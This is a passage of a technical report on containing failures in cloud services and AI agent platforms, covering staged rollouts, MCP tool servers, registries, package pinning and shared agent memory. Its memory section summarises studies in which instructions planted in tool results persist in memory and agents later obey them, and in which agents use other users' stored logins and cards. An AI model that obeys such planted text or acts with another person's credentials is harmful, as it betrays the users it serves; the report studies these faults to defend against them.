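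### Cloudflare's repairs

After its December outage, Cloudflare gave its repair programme priority over all other work. It planned to finish by the end of March 2026 and had finished by May. Cloudflare describes new safeguards for releasing configuration, handling bad files and separating groups of customers.

Cloudflare now releases most configuration changes in stages, as it already did with software. A change goes to a small group first, and to more only if that group stays healthy. Software goes first to Cloudflare's own employees, then to customers on the free plan, and then to increasing shares of paying customers. Each team defines in advance which measurements indicate trouble. A new component, Snapstone, bundles configuration changes so that they can follow the same process, and automatically reverses a change if the measurements worsen.

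If a bad file still arrives, servers should keep using the last good one. If there is no good file, each team has decided whether its part of the system should block traffic or let it through without the usual processing. Cloudflare's bot detection lets traffic through, because a website that admits some bots is better than one that is down. A login check would need to block traffic instead.

Cloudflare has only begun to run separate copies of its systems for separate groups of customers. It has gone furthest with Workers, its service for running customers' programs, which it has split into several independent copies. One copy serves only free customers and gets each change first. This approach has worked with more than 50 releases in one week, and Cloudflare plans to extend it to many other systems.

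Cloudflare expects that the change behind the November outage would now reach only a small percentage of traffic before the system reversed it. The company bases this on the design and gives no figures comparing outages before and after the programme.

In the common-cause model, staged rollout reduces the shared fraction. If all shared faults came from bad changes, and staging stopped nine out of ten of them, total failure would happen a tenth as often.

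### What staged rollout misses

A staged rollout only catches faults that appear before the next stage begins. Suppose an operator updates ten cells at ten-minute intervals and a defect takes 45 minutes to show. By then, five cells have the defect. With hourly intervals, only one does, but the last cell waits nine hours for the update, which leaves its customers exposed for longer if the update fixes a security flaw.

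Azure Front Door's outage on October 29, 2025, happened despite a staged rollout. Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla (2025), in *Azure Front Door*, explain that changes to customers' settings went through several stages but typically spread worldwide within five to ten minutes. At each stage, the servers loaded the faulty configuration, began to use it and reported success. They cleaned up the previous configuration only after every health check had passed, and a bug in that cleanup caused the crash.

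The completed rollout had also replaced the stored "last known good" configuration with the faulty one. Fallback works only if the system identifies good configurations correctly, and here it had marked the faulty one as good because nothing had crashed yet.

Microsoft changed the servers so that they finish all such work before they report success. It says that each stage can now detect such problems within ten seconds. It also added stages and longer waiting times, which lengthened a worldwide rollout to about 45 minutes. Each server now also runs a process called the Food Taster, which loads every new configuration first and handles no customer traffic. If that process crashes, the server keeps its old configuration. In a test in January 2026, Microsoft's engineers supplied a deliberately faulty configuration. The Food Taster crashed, the update stopped within about five seconds, and customers'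 traffic continued. By March, these safeguards had allowed Microsoft to shorten the worldwide rollout to about 20 minutes.

No practical waiting time during a rollout catches every delayed fault. The defect behind the Exchange outage of November 2026 stayed hidden for more than three months. Waiting also doesn't expose faults in code that never runs during the rollout, as happened with Google's Service Control. Google now wants new features in critical programs to start switched off, so that engineers can turn them on gradually, region by region.

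People can also bypass the stages. Front Door had a smaller outage on October 9, 2025. Its protection system had blocked a faulty configuration, but engineers bypassed that system during a manual cleanup. The configuration then reached the next stage and reduced availability by about 6% in Europe and 16% in Africa. Microsoft has since required cleanups to go through the same stages as any other change.

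Staging limits how far a change has spread by the time it fails, but a server failure still affects every customer on that server. Microsoft therefore also planned to divide Front Door into small cells, with a target date of June 2026.

### Running on existing state

A system has static stability if it keeps working on its existing state when the control plane is down. During the AWS outage of October 2025, customers had trouble starting new virtual machines for 14 hours, but the control plane's failure did not spread to the data plane, and machines that were already running stayed healthy throughout.

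It did not help customers who needed new machines. When some Redshift clusters' login credentials expired during the outage, Redshift tried to replace the clusters' machines but could not, and the clusters became unusable. AWS Lambda also ran short of capacity when failed health checks shut down some of its machines and it could not start others. A service is therefore statically stable only if it already has the machines it needs and nothing essential expires before the control plane returns.

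Components that restart are another weak point, because they may have to fetch their state from the control plane. Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026) lists a disruption on September 30, 2026, in which some recently upgraded network gateways could not retrieve their configuration from the control plane. Keeping a copy of the state on the machine reduces this dependence, but an old copy can be wrong. For example, a customer whose access the operator has just revoked may keep that access until the control plane is working again.

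### Limits on retries and automatic repairs

Programs that lose a service at the same time tend to retry at the same time. Google had a switch for turning off the faulty part of Service Control, and its engineers applied it everywhere within 40 minutes. Most regions then recovered, but in us-central1, one of the largest, the restarting programs all read from the same database and overloaded it. Recovery there took up to about two hours and 40 minutes.

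The usual remedy is exponential backoff with jitter. A program doubles its wait after each failed attempt, for instance from one second to two and then four, and adds a random amount so that programs don't all retry at the same moment. Service Control lacked this. Physalia's clients use it, and its cells also reject new requests when they are already handling as many as they can. Because the number of clients is limited, this caps the load.

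Backoff spreads attempts over time but doesn't stop new users from arriving. After Cloudflare replaced the faulty file in November, a backlog of login attempts overwhelmed its control panel for almost another hour, until engineers added capacity. A service open to the whole internet can't limit how many clients it has, as Physalia does, so it has to refuse some requests when it is full.

Automatic repairs need similar limits. AWS is restricting how much capacity one of its load balancers can remove when health checks fail, much as it restricted how fast Physalia's control plane can act. This keeps most of the working machines in service if the checks are wrong, but the load balancer may keep sending some requests to broken machines for longer when a whole zone really has failed.

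## Dividing the tools and registries that agents share

An agent platform can put each customer in a separate cell but still connect all their agents to the same outside tool. If that tool fails, it fails in every cell at once. How far the damage spreads depends on what the agents share at each step, from finding a tool to reading its answer.

### From registry entry to result

In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the application that runs an agent, called the host, connects to each tool server through a separate client. The protocol's *Architecture* (2026) includes the design principle that a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers. The host keeps the conversation and passes on only what each server needs.

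Suppose the online shop's agent has to track a parcel.

1. The shop's engineers, or the host itself, look up a tracking server in a registry. The entry gives the server's name and version, and either a software package to download or a web address.
2. If the entry names a package, the host installs it and runs the server on the shop's own machines. If it gives an address, the tool's provider runs the server and the host only connects to it.
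3. The client asks the server which tools it offers. The answer lists each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and the inputs it needs, such as a parcel number.
4. The model reads the descriptions and chooses a tool, and the client sends the call with the parcel number.
5. The server returns a result, often as text, and the client passes it to the model.

Tenants can share something at every step.

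| Step | What tenants may share | What a fault there can do |
|---|---|---|
| Registry entry | The catalogue | Direct new users to the wrong server |
| Installation | The package and the other packages it needs | Run bad code on every machine that installs it |
| Tool description | The server's list, or a stored copy of it | Mislead every model that reads it |
| Call | The server's capacity and credentials | Stop all tenants' calls or expose their accounts |
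| Result | The server's data | Give one tenant's data, or false text, to another's agent |

A model infers what a tool is for from its description, so a bad description can mislead an agent before it calls any tool. Many agents may also read the same stored copy. Aklivity's *Listing Cache* documents a gateway, a program between agents and tool servers, that merges several servers' tool lists and by default keeps the result for five minutes. Agents could therefore receive a faulty description for up to five minutes after the provider corrects it.

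Some lists differ between users because the users have different permissions. Since July 2026, a server has had to mark each list as public or private, and a shared gateway must not give one user's private list to another. The Model Context Protocol specification treats an unmarked list as public. However, according to Model Context Protocol's *Caching hints*, the official Python software for building servers marks every list as private and already out of date unless the programmer decides otherwise.

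The same revision removed sessions from the protocol. Previously, all of a client's requests had to go to the server copy that opened its session, or the copies had to share a session store. Now each request carries what the server needs to process it, so any copy can answer and a simple load balancer can send requests to the copies in turn (Model Context Protocol, 2026). This removes a shared store that could fail, but retries can now carry a poison request to every copy.

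An operator who wants shuffle sharding therefore has to limit each tenant to its own set of copies. The new version makes this routing easier by repeating the tool's name in a header, so a gateway can limit a slow search tool separately without reading the message body. Servers can also have selected arguments, such as a region, copied into headers. The tenant's identity should come from the caller's credentials, not from an argument, because the model fills in the arguments and may get them wrong.

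### One tool server for everyone, for each tenant or for each session

An operator can run one tool server for all tenants, one for each tenant, or one for each session (a single user's conversation or task). Companies use all three, and the same fault affects each differently.

| Arrangement | Overload | Data mix-up | Takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| One for all tenants | Can slow down everyone's calls | Can show any tenant's data to another | Exposes every tenant's data and credentials on the server |
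| One per tenant | Slows down that tenant's calls | Stays among that tenant's users | Exposes one tenant |
| One per session | Slows down that session | Has no other session's data in memory to mix in | Exposes what that session can access |

The separate servers contain these faults only if they don't share something else, such as a database. They may also call the same outside service, such as the parcel carrier's, and overload it together while each stays within its own limit. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) requires servers to rate-limit calls, but the operator has to make sure that the combined limits don't exceed what the outside service can handle.

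Asana, which makes project-planning software, launched a tool server on May 1, 2025 that let customers' AI tools search and summarise their projects. Many customers shared the server, and on June 4 Asana discovered a flaw that had exposed organisations' data to users in other organisations for over a month, according to BeyondMachines. Asana estimated that the incident affected about 1,000 customers, and the data involved included task details, comments and uploaded files (Security Boulevard, 2025).

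Asana took the server offline and corrected its code. On June 16 it warned every customer whose users included someone using the server and offered them logs to check whether others might have seen their data, UpGuard reports. The server was back online on June 17, according to Mashable (2025). The system lacked a partition between customers' data. Giving each customer a separate tool server would have created that partition only if each server could read only its own customer's data. If all the servers have full access to one database, a bug in their shared code can still return the wrong customer's records.

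MCP's removal of sessions makes this kind of check more important. For example, a server that keeps a shopping basket now gives the agent an identifier for the basket, and the model includes it in later calls. The protocol's documentation advises servers to check on every call that the caller is allowed to use that basket. MCP also dropped the command for listing running tasks, because without sessions a server could not safely limit the list to the requesting client's tasks.

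Axonius, a cybersecurity company, faced the same choice when it added AI agents to a product with hundreds of separate customer environments. HKU SPACE's *How Axonius built secure multi-tenant AI agents on Bedrock AgentCore*, a reprint of an AWS post, describes the option of a shared agent whose code reads the customer's identity from a signed token and directs each tool call to that customer's data. ZenML's *Multi-Tenant AI Agent Deployment with Secure Isolation Using Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) reports that Axonius instead gave each customer a dedicated agent. As with cells, this stronger isolation costs more than a shared pool, according to AWS.

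AWS's service for running agents also separates sessions, giving each one a small virtual machine with its own processor time, memory and files (AWS, *Use isolated sessions for agents*). The service destroys the machine after 15 minutes without activity, or after eight hours at most (AWS). An attacker who has taken over the session loses the machine at that point but keeps any credentials copied from it. AWS does not check which user belongs to which session and tells customers to enforce this in their own software. If that software gives two users the same session, they share a machine.

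Destroying the machine also destroys what the tool had stored there. Perfsys, a consultancy that builds on AWS, wanted a person to review each private sales offer before a tool submitted it. But it found no reliable place in the session for the server to keep the offer between the first call and the call confirming it. An outside database can hold such records, but if sessions or tenants share that database, it also needs to be partitioned.

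### Gateways and the credentials they hold

Tool servers usually need credentials to act for a user. The authorisation rules of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) require a client to state which server it wants a token for, and require each server to reject tokens that were not issued for it. A token stolen from the parcel tracker should therefore not work on the payment server. This protection depends on the company's login system supporting tokens restricted in this way.

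A shared gateway can undo much of this separation. HKU SPACE's *It's safe to close your laptop now*, another reprint from AWS, describes a gateway that gives different coding agents the same tools, such as GitHub and Slack, through one address. The gateway holds the real tokens, so an attacker who takes over an agent can't copy them, although the agent can still misuse the tools through the gateway. An attacker who takes over the gateway may get all the tokens.

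Suppose 100 tenants each use 20 tools, and every tenant has a separate token for every tool. Taking over one shared tool server exposes 100 tokens, while taking over the gateway exposes all 2,000. Giving each cell of ten tenants its own gateway reduces the exposure to 200 tokens, and giving each tenant its own reduces it to 20. Each gateway must also have its own administrator credentials, because anyone who stole shared credentials could control every gateway.

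Smithery, a registry that also runs tool servers for their developers, lacked this last kind of partition. In June 2025, the security company GitGuardian found a configuration bug there that exposed an administrator's token. Smithery used the token for its store of software images, but the token also gave control over the machines that ran 3,243 applications, most of them tool servers and the rest part of Smithery's own systems. Running the servers as separate applications gave no protection against someone with the token, who could give commands to all of them.

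GitGuardian reported the flaw on June 13. Smithery replaced the token the next day and finished the repair on June 15. GitGuardian found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw. A token limited to the image store would not have given access to the thousands of running servers.

An attacker who controlled a server could also have collected the keys that Smithery's users sent to it, and most of the servers relied on keys that stay valid for a long time. GitGuardian recommends OAuth, a standard for granting limited access that the user can withdraw. But OAuth doesn't solve the problem of concentration. In an attack on the sales software company Salesloft, also in 2025, attackers exploited the way it stored its customers' OAuth credentials.

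### The official registry and its copies

Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry* describes the official catalogue of public tool servers. The registry opened as a preview in September 2025 and is still in preview. It stores only information about servers, while the software itself comes from package stores such as PyPI, the main public source of Python packages. The registry verifies that a publisher owns the name it uses, but leaves code checks to the package stores and to the registries that copy its entries.

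Agents' host applications are supposed to use copies of the official registry rather than consult it directly. Marketplaces and other registries copy its entries about once an hour, store them in their own databases, and add ratings or security checks. Anthropic's *MCP Subregistry Server* is an existing example. The official registry doesn't accept servers that only a company's own staff can use, so a company needs a private registry for those. When the project launched the official registry, it expected such private registries to build on it as a common source (Model Context Protocol, 2025).

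This division protects the copies from an outage of the original. The official registry does not guarantee its availability. Its working group set a target of at least 99.9%, but automatic monitoring was still a plan in April 2026 (Model Context Protocol). During an outage, copies with their own databases can still serve existing entries, and agents can keep using tools they have already found.

A registry's owner can also close it. Google added a registry to its cloud service in December 2025 and ended the registry's support for MCP servers on July 30, 2026. According to Google Cloud's *Cloud API Registry release notes*, supported tools stayed available at their own addresses, but customers could no longer look them up in the registry. A company with a local copy of the entries would still have had the addresses.

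A mirror that copies entries hourly and automatically accepts everything passes a bad entry on to its users within about an hour. It can protect them from bad entries only if it holds new ones back until someone has checked them or some time has passed.

### Pinned versions and delayed adoption

An operator pins a version by choosing one exact release and staying with it until someone decides to change. According to Model Context Protocol's *Versioning Published MCP Servers*, the official registry supports this by preventing publishers from changing a version's entry after publication and by rejecting entries with open-ended versions such as "1.x". These rules do not protect operators who always install the version marked "latest", because that label moves to new releases.

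A pinned server may still download unpinned software. If version 1.2.3 of the parcel tracker needs another package and accepts any release of it, installations on different days can contain different code. A lock file prevents this by listing the exact version of every package and its hash, a fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the package.

A compromise of LiteLLM, a Python package that connects programs to many providers' models, tested these precautions on March 24, 2026. Many agent systems install LiteLLM as part of other software. Attackers published two versions that stole passwords and keys from the machines that installed them. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) states that users downloaded the bad versions more than 119,000 times in the two hours and 32 minutes before PyPI blocked the package. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says they were available for only about 40 minutes,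 but PyPI hosted the package and measured the time from upload to block.

PyPI estimates that 40 to 50% of LiteLLM installations automatically fetched the newest version. At the usual rate of about 1,700 installations a minute, there would have been roughly 258,000 in that time, so the 119,000 downloads were about 46% of the total. One automated system may download a package many times, so the number of affected organisations was probably much smaller. Customers who used LiteLLM's official container image were unaffected because it pinned its packages. The others had no partition between a version's publication and its installation.

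Delaying the adoption of new tool versions partitions the agents that share a tool. Suppose a platform runs 10,000 agents, and 1% of them adopt a new version on its first day. If the version is bad and someone discovers the fault within 12 hours, at most 100 agents are exposed, or about 50 if those agents update evenly over the day. With automatic updating, all 10,000 may be exposed. Delayed adoption works like a staged rollout, except that users set the stages themselves instead of relying on the publisher.

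The 12 hours must include the time a warning takes to arrive. A mirror that copies the official registry once an hour can delay the warning by up to an hour. Operators should delay only new versions and let withdrawals through immediately. A mirror that also delayed withdrawals by three days would keep offering a bad version for three days after it was withdrawn.

PyPI suggests waiting three days before installing new releases. The Python package installer uv already supported this at the time of the attack, and PyPI announced that pip, the standard installer, soon would too. A three-day wait would have avoided the bad LiteLLM versions. But waiting also delays security fixes, so some update tools skip the wait for them by default.

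The protection depends on someone finding the fault in time. Integrity360 says researchers at FutureSearch discovered the LiteLLM attack because a mistake in the malicious code overloaded their machine. Trend Micro thinks better-written code would have gone unnoticed. If everyone waited three days, no ordinary user would notice such a crash during that time, and detection would depend on the people who routinely scan new packages. PyPI works with such researchers, and their reports led it to automatically block a second compromised package, telnyx, after three hours and 42 minutes.

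If every agent waits exactly three days before installing an update, a defect that nobody has found by then reaches them all on the fourth day. Staggering the delays avoids this. The platform could update 1% of its agents immediately (preferably test agents without valuable credentials), another 10% after three days and the rest after a week. A defect found on the fifth day would then have reached 11% of the agents.

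A private registry can manage these groups. MLflow's *Manage Versions and Aliases* describes one in which each version has a status, from draft to deleted, and an alias is a label that points to a version. If all agents follow the label "production", pointing it to a new version updates them all at once. With a separate label for each cell, the operator can update one cell at a time.

Pinning is much weaker for a server that the tool's provider runs. The registry entry then fixes only the address, and the provider can change the code or the tool descriptions for every user at any time. VirusTotal (2025) recommended that users pin and hash tool servers much as they would browser extensions. To apply this to a remote server, the host could store a hash of the approved descriptions and ask for a new review when they change. The hash would detect a changed description, but not a change in the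 tool's behavior if the description stayed the same. If the provider also publishes the server as a package, the operator can avoid the problem by running a pinned copy.

### What registries still have to share

Separate registries still need to use the same name for the same server. If one company's mirror uses "parcel-tracker" for the carrier's server and another uses it for a different program, instructions written for one mirror will install the wrong software from the other. UpGuard warns that a registry that treats capital and lowercase letters as different could let a stranger register "hubspot" beside the real "HubSpot". The official registry ties each name to a verified GitHub account or web domain, which shows who published a server but not whether the server is safe. An attacker who takes over the account can publish under the real name.

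Gateways need similar care with tool names, because MCP requires a name to be unique only within one server. Two servers may both offer a tool called "search", and a gateway that confuses them could send a confidential query to the wrong company. MCP recommends adding a server identifier to each tool's name.

Notices of withdrawal also have to reach every copy of a registry. When the official registry removes a server, it changes the server's status to "deleted" but leaves the entry readable, so that mirrors can detect the change and drop the server from their own lists (Model Context Protocol). This stops new installations only where the mirrors act on it. It does not uninstall anything, so each operator needs a record of which agents run which version to stop the bad versions. A missing notice doesn't mean a server is safe, because the registry's policy is not to remove servers merely for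 having security flaws.

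## Dividing the memory that agents share

Agents can write to a shared memory store as well as read it, unlike a registry, which they only read. Any agent with access can change what the others will read, without a release or a review. A record it writes may influence another agent months after the first has finished its task. Restarting the agents doesn't help, because the record stays in the store.

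### The path of one record

Suppose a carrier's drivers go on strike, and the manager of an online shop tells the returns agent to refund late parcels until Friday without checking where they are. The instruction is sensible, but it can do harm after five ordinary steps.

1. The agent finishes its task, and the memory software saves the instruction along with the other messages and tool results.
2. A language model summarises the task for later use. It writes "refund late parcels without checking tracking" and leaves out the Friday limit.
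3. The software turns the summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. It may also merge the summary with related ones.
4. Weeks later, another agent handles a complaint about a late parcel. The store returns the few records whose embeddings are closest to the complaint. Unless the search also checks who wrote a record and for whom, anyone's record can come back.
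5. The model reads the record as part of its instructions and refunds a parcel that arrived yesterday.

Summarising can also make a record look more reliable than it is. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which users made claims in one session and the agents' notes sometimes recorded them with more confidence than the users had expressed. Editing the notes made the agents rely on the claims less. *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a summary may appear harmless and still steer what a model writes later. Scanning stored text for harmful content can therefore miss such a summary.

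### How far a planted instruction gets

An attacker can enter at the first step by hiding an instruction in an email or web page that the agent reads. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) measured how often such an instruction gets through each later step. They built 155 sequences of tasks, which they call trajectories, from office work, travel, banking and workplace chat. Of these, 93 stay within one field and 62 mix all four. Half of the mixed trajectories start with about 50 harmless conversations already in memory.

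The agent starts each task with an empty context, so memory is the only one of its own records that carries text from one task to the next. The researchers added an instruction, such as to transfer $10 to a certain account, to a single tool result, usually in the first task. They then tracked the instruction through five open-source memory systems. The table shows the single-field sequences, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent's model. For the last column, another model reworded the instruction to suit each memory system.

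| Memory system | Sequences that stored the instruction | Later tasks that retrieved it | Later tasks that carried it out | The same, after rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 99% | 90% | 21% | 44% |
| Graphiti | 98% | 33% | 8% | 9% |
| Letta | 99% | 65% | 15% | 46% |
| Mem0 | 61% | 57% | 8% | 21% |
| Memora | 98% | 86% | 20% | 30% |

All five systems were susceptible. The share of tasks in which an agent carries out the planted instruction equals the share in which it retrieves the instruction multiplied by how often it obeys after reading it. With the original wording, agents obeyed about 23% of the time in every system except Mem0, where they obeyed 14% of the time. This gives 0.90 × 0.23 = 21% for A-MEM and 0.33 × 0.23 = 8% for Graphiti, so nearly all the difference between them comes from retrieval. Graphiti keeps the full text of each task but returns only short facts extracted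 from it. In one case the researchers inspected, those facts left out the planted instruction. Rewording the instruction mainly affected obedience, which rose from 24% to 64% with Letta.

In the sequences that began with 50 conversations, the planted instruction competed with many other records. No system carried it out in more than about 5% of later tasks, and Letta never did. But a low rate per task can still affect many users over time. With Memora, 45% of these sequences included at least one task where the agent did what the attacker wanted.

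The systems used their own search methods and returned different amounts of text, so the figures are comparisons of complete products and cannot show which part of a design protects best. A language model also judged whether a record contained the instruction.

### Records that are right for one user and wrong for another

The strike instruction caused harm without an attacker. In *No Attacker Needed*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of fault with agents that serve several people in one organisation. Two of their three tests used hospital databases and the third used a simulated Slack workspace. In one case, a user asked for the most frequent lab tests and wanted microbiology cultures included for one dashboard. The agent saved its solution. When a later user asked for the most frequent lab tests without asking for cultures to be included, the agent reused the solution and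 returned an incorrect list.

In the three tests, such records changed the outcome of 57%, 60% and 71% of later users' tasks. The researchers wrote the 34 source requests to cause errors if reused, and paired them with related tasks that the agent otherwise completed correctly. The percentages therefore measure how often an agent misapplies a conflicting record, and real organisations may have fewer conflicts. The agent ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. In one of the hospital databases, nearly all the failures were confident wrong answers.

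Sharing memory is more dangerous when it holds passwords. So, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Credential Is It?*, put 763 logins from 99 simulated users into one store and had it return the five notes that best matched each task. Those notes included another user's login for 84.7% of the apps that tasks needed. The figure ranged from 28.9% to 99.6% across 54 versions of the store and its search method. Only dividing the store by user reduced it to zero.

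Agents rarely used the wrong login, however. In one set of 60 tasks it happened three times, and in two others never. So and colleagues express the chance of harm as a product:

P(harm) = P(exposure) × P(use, given exposure) × P(change, given use)

Exposure means that another user's login reaches the model, use means that the agent acts with that login, and change means that the other user's account is altered. In the pooled store, the exposure factor was large but the use factor was close to zero.

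The second factor rose sharply when the memory lacked the user's login for an app and presented a single login belonging to someone else as the user's. The team deliberately set up this situation for seven models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-6 Sol. The models used the wrong login in 80 to 94% of runs and changed the other person's account in up to 43%. In one run, the agent bought the right earbuds with a stranger's saved card and passed all nine of the benchmark's checks.

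Naming the owner in each note reduced misuse from 92 of 305 runs to one, with the notes otherwise identical. But when a note wrongly named the current user as the owner, much of the misuse returned. The name must come from the login system, because a model that writes its own notes can name the wrong owner. So and colleagues treat naming as a second layer behind access control, because even a correct name only influences the model and does not restrict what it can read.

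### Memory Contagion: how many bad records are too many?

Operators would have less reason to divide the store if a few bad records among many did no harm. Liu (2026), in *Memory Contagion*, studied how an agent's behaviour changes with the share of biased records in its memory. The bias came from an evaluator, a program that scores answers and selects which ones to keep.

In the main design, a first agent answered 20 open questions four times each. An evaluator that preferred longer answers chose which ones went into a biased store, and a neutral evaluator chose the answers for a clean store. The planted bias was small. Stored answers averaged 298 words in one store and 290 in the other. A second agent then answered new questions, once with each store.

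Liu scored the second agent's answers and measured the difference between the two sets of scores as a Wasserstein distance, written Γ. This is the average amount by which the scores in one set must move to match the other. If one set is 1, 2 and 3 and the other is 2, 3 and 4, the distance is 1. The experiment's distances have no familiar unit, so they are useful only for comparing with one another.

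With DeepSeek V4-Chat and a store that merged records without losing information, Γ was 13.18 (95% confidence interval 9.05 to 21.10, from three runs). The second agent picked up the preference through the records alone. When a language model summarised the records, Γ fell to 2.03, probably because summarising shortens long answers.

The effect did not appear in newer models. DeepSeek V4-Pro had a Γ of 0.00 in three runs, and so did Claude Sonnet 4.6 in one exploratory run. These comparisons used only 12 questions to fill the store and six to test the second agent.

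Liu also tried an evaluator that preferred appeals to authority, such as "studies show". This bias did not spread in any of 15 controlled runs. An earlier run gave 11.45, but Liu could not reproduce that result and does not count it as a finding.

For the length bias, Liu then varied the share of biased records.

| Biased records in the store | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
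| Γ | 1.2 | 3.8 | 6.1 | 7.9 | 9.7 |

Liu concludes that there was "no observed safe threshold", but this doesn't prove that none exists. The lowest share tested above zero was 20%, so a threshold at 5% or 10% would fit the results equally well. Liu also gives no confidence interval for the distance at 20%. Because a distance can't be negative, random variation alone tends to push it above zero.

Smaller shares of biased records may behave differently, because the agent retrieved five records per question. If it draws them at random and 20% are biased, the chance of getting at least one biased record is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. At 1%, the chance is about 5%. But a single record can do harm if it contains a login or a payment instruction, and the search is more likely to retrieve it when it closely matches the task. Operators therefore can't infer from Liu's results whether a small share is safe.

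### Four ways to divide a store

Leakage between users is the easiest of these faults to stop. *MemLeak: Cross-user semantic leakage in multi-tenant AI agent memory*, published by Mudgal, Zhao and colleagues in October 2026, reports experiments with invented users in which searches of a pooled store returned other users' records. Three measures each blocked this leak: separate stores, a search filter based on each record's owner, and an ownership check on the results before the model saw them. This account of the experiments comes from Lin and colleagues, who added it to their April survey in a later revision.

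Checking who owns each note only after the search can leave an agent with too little. In So and colleagues' pooled store, every note the search returned belonged to someone else for 79.5% of the apps that tasks needed. A check would discard all of these notes, even if the user's own login was further down the list. Filtering during the search avoids this by considering only the user's own records.

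Consider a platform with 100 tenants, each running ten agents. It can divide their memory in four ways.

**One store with labels.** All 1,000 agents use the same database. The memory service labels each saved record with the tenant's identity, taken from the agent's login, and filters each search to return only that tenant's records. This is cheap and stops ordinary leakage, but a single query without the filter can expose all 100 tenants, much as the flaw in Asana's tool server did. If the database crashes or fills up, all 1,000 agents lose their memory.

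**One store per tenant.** Each tenant has its own database and a login that works only for that database, so a query that lacks a filter can't reach another tenant's records. If the databases run on separate machines, a takeover or an overload also stays within one tenant, as with separate tool servers. But each tenant's ten agents still share all of its memory. The contamination in *No Attacker Needed* passed between colleagues in one organisation, so a separate store for each organisation would not have prevented any of it.

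**Giving each agent its own store** keeps the strike instruction with the returns agent, so it can't mislead the shop's other nine. It also stops the agents from learning from one another's experience. An agent that serves several people needs a separate store for each person to get the same protection. Agents with separate stores may still be linked through the outside world. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) describes how an infection can pass between assistants with private memories through files their users share.

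Partitioning memory does not protect an agent that poisons its own store. Each sequence in *MemoryDojo* involved one agent with one memory, and the planted instruction still returned in later tasks. Dividing a store can also make matters worse for the agent whose share contains the bad records, because ten bad records that make up 1% of a common store of 1,000 would make up 20% of a private store of 50.

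An operator can go further and divide one agent's memory by subject. In the mixed sequences, a planted instruction about one subject, such as banking, could also take effect during a task on another, such as travel. This happened in four of the five memory systems. *Mitigating Unintended Memory Use in LLMs via Structured Memory* sorted a user's memories into fixed subject areas before the model read them. This reduced leakage between subjects in six of seven models, and areas that adapted to the content reduced it in all seven.

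One design gives each agent a private store for its records and adds a common store. To share a record, an agent submits a copy to a checker, which decides whether the record may enter the common store and who may read it there. Each agent searches both its own store and the common one. A record about one customer's refund would stay private, while a record that a carrier has changed its web address could go to everyone.

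*Always-On Agents* (2026) gives a useful rule for this path: a shared write may keep or narrow a record's audience but must never silently widen it. A summary of one public and one private record should therefore stay private unless someone explicitly approves a wider audience. The checker also can't rely on a fixed list of private subjects, because one person may consider private what another is willing to share, as in the survey answers on which *Who Remembers What?* (2026) bases its tests.

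This protection depends on how well the checker works. In *No Attacker Needed*, a language model rewrote each interaction before it entered the common store, to remove preferences that applied only to one user. Contamination fell from 57% to 6% on the Slack workspace. On the two hospital databases, where the records included program code, it fell only from 71% to 33% and from 60% to 41%. For instance, the rewriting removed the sentence about counting cultures as lab tests but left the code that counted them.

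| Design | Leak between tenants | Bad record from another agent of the same tenant | Agent's own bad record | Crash or overload of one store |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One store with labels | Blocked if every search applies the filter | Spreads | Remains | Affects all 1,000 agents |
| One store per tenant | Blocked unless the stores share a login | Spreads | Remains | Affects ten agents |
| One store per agent | Blocked unless the stores share a login | Blocked | Remains | Affects one agent |
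| Private stores and a common one | Depends on the checker for shared records | Depends on the checker | Remains, and may pass the checker | Common store: all agents lose shared records but keep private ones |

A platform can combine these designs, for example by giving each tenant a separate database and using private stores with a checked path inside each database. A checker's mistake would then reach at most ten agents.

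### Removing a bad record and what came from it

An operator can restart a crashed server from a known good copy of its software. Cleaning a bad record out of a memory store is harder because later records may derive from it.

Suppose record A is the strike instruction. A model combines it with nine other records into summary B. An agent reads B, refunds a parcel and writes in record C that the shop refunds late parcels immediately. Deleting A leaves B and C in place, and either can lead to another wrong refund. The store may also hold easily overlooked copies of A, such as its embedding or a cached search result. *Memorization by Design in Foundation-Model Agents* (2026) warns that, for this reason, deleting the original may not be enough.

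In *MemoryDojo*, when an agent retrieved a reworded instruction, it received at least one descendant in 37 to 63% of cases, depending on the memory system. Some of these agents retrieved only descendants, so deleting the original would not have protected them. In another study that Lin and colleagues describe, an agent repeatedly turned its experience into new skills. Removing the harmful source skills recovered little of the lost performance, and also removing all their descendants recovered more, but not all of it.

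Deleting personal information runs into the same difficulty. *FORGETMENOT* (2026) tested five commercial agents, and all five still revealed something after users deleted all their memories. In *MemLeak* (2026), which predates Mudgal and colleagues' paper of the same name, deleted facts could be reconstructed from the user's remaining texts in 18.3% of cases and from remaining images in 12.0%.

To clean up reliably, the store has to note where each record came from, and which records came from it. The operator can then proceed in order:

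1. Hide A and all its descendants from searches, so that no agent uses them during the repair.
2. Rebuild B from the nine good records.
3. Check whether C has any support apart from B, and delete it if not.
4. Find the actions that agents took because of these records, such as refunds, and correct them separately. No change to the store can bring the money back.

Step 1 requires knowing what influenced a summary. A model that read ten records may have used only one, and it can't reliably report which. The safe assumption is that the summary depends on all ten, but this can make a small deletion very large. Lin and colleagues report a test of LinEra, a system that follows this rule. Its developers deleted 1% of the messages in ten long conversations. When the model had summarised whole sessions, 73% of the derived memories went too. When it had summarised four messages at a time, only 3.8%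 did. (With four messages per summary, the chance that at least one is among the deleted 1% is 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 3.9%.)

Before the system rebuilt the deleted memories, the agent's score for answering questions about the conversations fell from 27.8 to 13.8 with whole-session summaries, but only from 31.8 to 30.7 with short ones. An operator can therefore limit how much a later cleanup harms the agent's answers by having the model summarise small groups of records. The test used a small, older model, Qwen2.5-7B, so the scores themselves would probably be higher with a current one.

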